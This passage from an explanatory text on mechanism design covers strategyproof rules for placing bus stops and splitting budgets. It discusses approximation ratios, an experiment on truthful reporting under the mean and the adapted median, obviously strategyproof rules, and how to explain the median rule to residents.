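With two stops, each household uses the nearer one and the median no longer applies, but the council can build at the two outermost reports. For the five households, stops at 0.10 and 0.80 give a total distance of 0.35, compared with a minimum of 0.30. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, show that this rule has a ratio of n − 2 for total distance and that no deterministic truthful rule does better with five or more agents. For three or more stops, no anonymous, deterministic truthful rule has a bounded ratio. If a single stop can go anywhere in a town, the council can take the median of the east–west positions and the median of the north–south positions. No individual can gain by lying, but a group can. Suppose one household lives 100 metres east of the stop, another lives 100 metres north of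 it and a third lives far to the south-west. If the first two both report the point halfway between their homes, the stop moves there and each walks 71 metres. The rule's ratio for total distance is √2, or about 1.41, the best for a deterministic truthful rule, and Barak lowers it to about 1.27 by rotating the axes at random. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median in the Euclidean Plane*, finds the exact ratio with random rotation for p-norms with p between 1 and 2, where a higher p gives long walks more weight. The ratio is 1.35 at p = 1.5 and approaches √2 as p approaches 2, so random rotation helps less as p rises.

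### When people do not see that the truth is best

A truthful rule gives people no reason to lie, but they may not know that. In the budget experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, described earlier, each group used either the mean or the adapted median. Participants did better the closer the result was to their own ideal budget. They played three rounds knowing one another's ideal budgets and five rounds knowing only their own.

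Participants reported truthfully more often under the median than under the mean, but less often than Puppe and Rollmann had expected from the theory. Under the mean, participants exaggerated when it was easy to see how.

Voters can sometimes gain by lying under the adapted median, because it scales the medians for the three projects up or down to fit the budget. Puppe and Rollmann give an example with a budget of 100 and a voter whose ideal is 20, 20 and 60. Honest reports lead to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If this voter reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them to use up the budget gives exactly the voter's ideal. In two of the four set-ups in the experiment, one voter could have gained from a lie like this, but nobody managed to. People did tell other lies under this rule that gained them nothing.

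The pointless lies seem to have done limited damage, since the adapted median gave significantly higher total welfare than the mean whether or not people knew one another's ideals. Once the decision is final, a council that uses the ordinary median can check for more serious mistakes by asking residents whether they would have preferred the stop further left or further right. If clearly more than half choose the same direction, the stop isn't at the true median.

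Researchers have also studied which rules make it easy to see that honesty is the best strategy. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2020), in *On obvious strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, use Li's 2017 definition. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if the designer can question people in turn so that, whenever somebody has to answer, the worst possible result of telling the truth is at least as good for them as the best possible result of lying.

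The median fails this test. Suppose the council questions the household at 0.60 first. If it tells the truth, the other four might all live at 0, and the stop would go there. If it lies, the other four might all live at 0.60, and the stop would go there instead. Changing the order doesn't help, because whichever household goes first faces the same problem.

The leftmost rule passes this test. An official starts at the left end and moves right in small steps, asking at each step whether anyone wants the stop there, and places it at the first spot where someone says yes. If a household further right says yes too early, the stop goes at the current spot. If the household says no until the official reaches its home, the stop can't end up farther from its home than that spot.

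MidOrNearest passes too. The official first asks each household which half of the street it lives in. If there are households in both halves, the stop goes in the middle. Otherwise the official walks from the middle towards the households until one says it lives at that point, and puts the stop there. A household that names the wrong half can never do better than a stop in the middle, which is the worst that can happen if it names the correct half.

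For a finite list of possible locations, Arribillaga and colleagues identify all the obviously strategyproof rules that can choose any location on the list, and give an algorithm that constructs the questions for each rule. With three or more agents, a phantom rule is obviously strategyproof only if all its phantoms are at one point, because otherwise the first agent questioned faces the same problem as under the median. The anonymous and efficient rules that are obviously strategyproof are therefore the same ones that resist fake identities.

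A council that prefers the median can still explain it clearly. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), which is about assigning people to institutions, recommends telling each participant that other people's reports determine a menu of options, and that the participant will get their favourite option on that menu, according to their own report. For the bus stop, the form could say: "Your neighbours' answers determine a stretch of the street. The stop will go at the point on that stretch closest to the position you give." This explanation restates the earlier option-set proof and adds only two sentences to the form, though it doesn't make the median obviously strategyproof.
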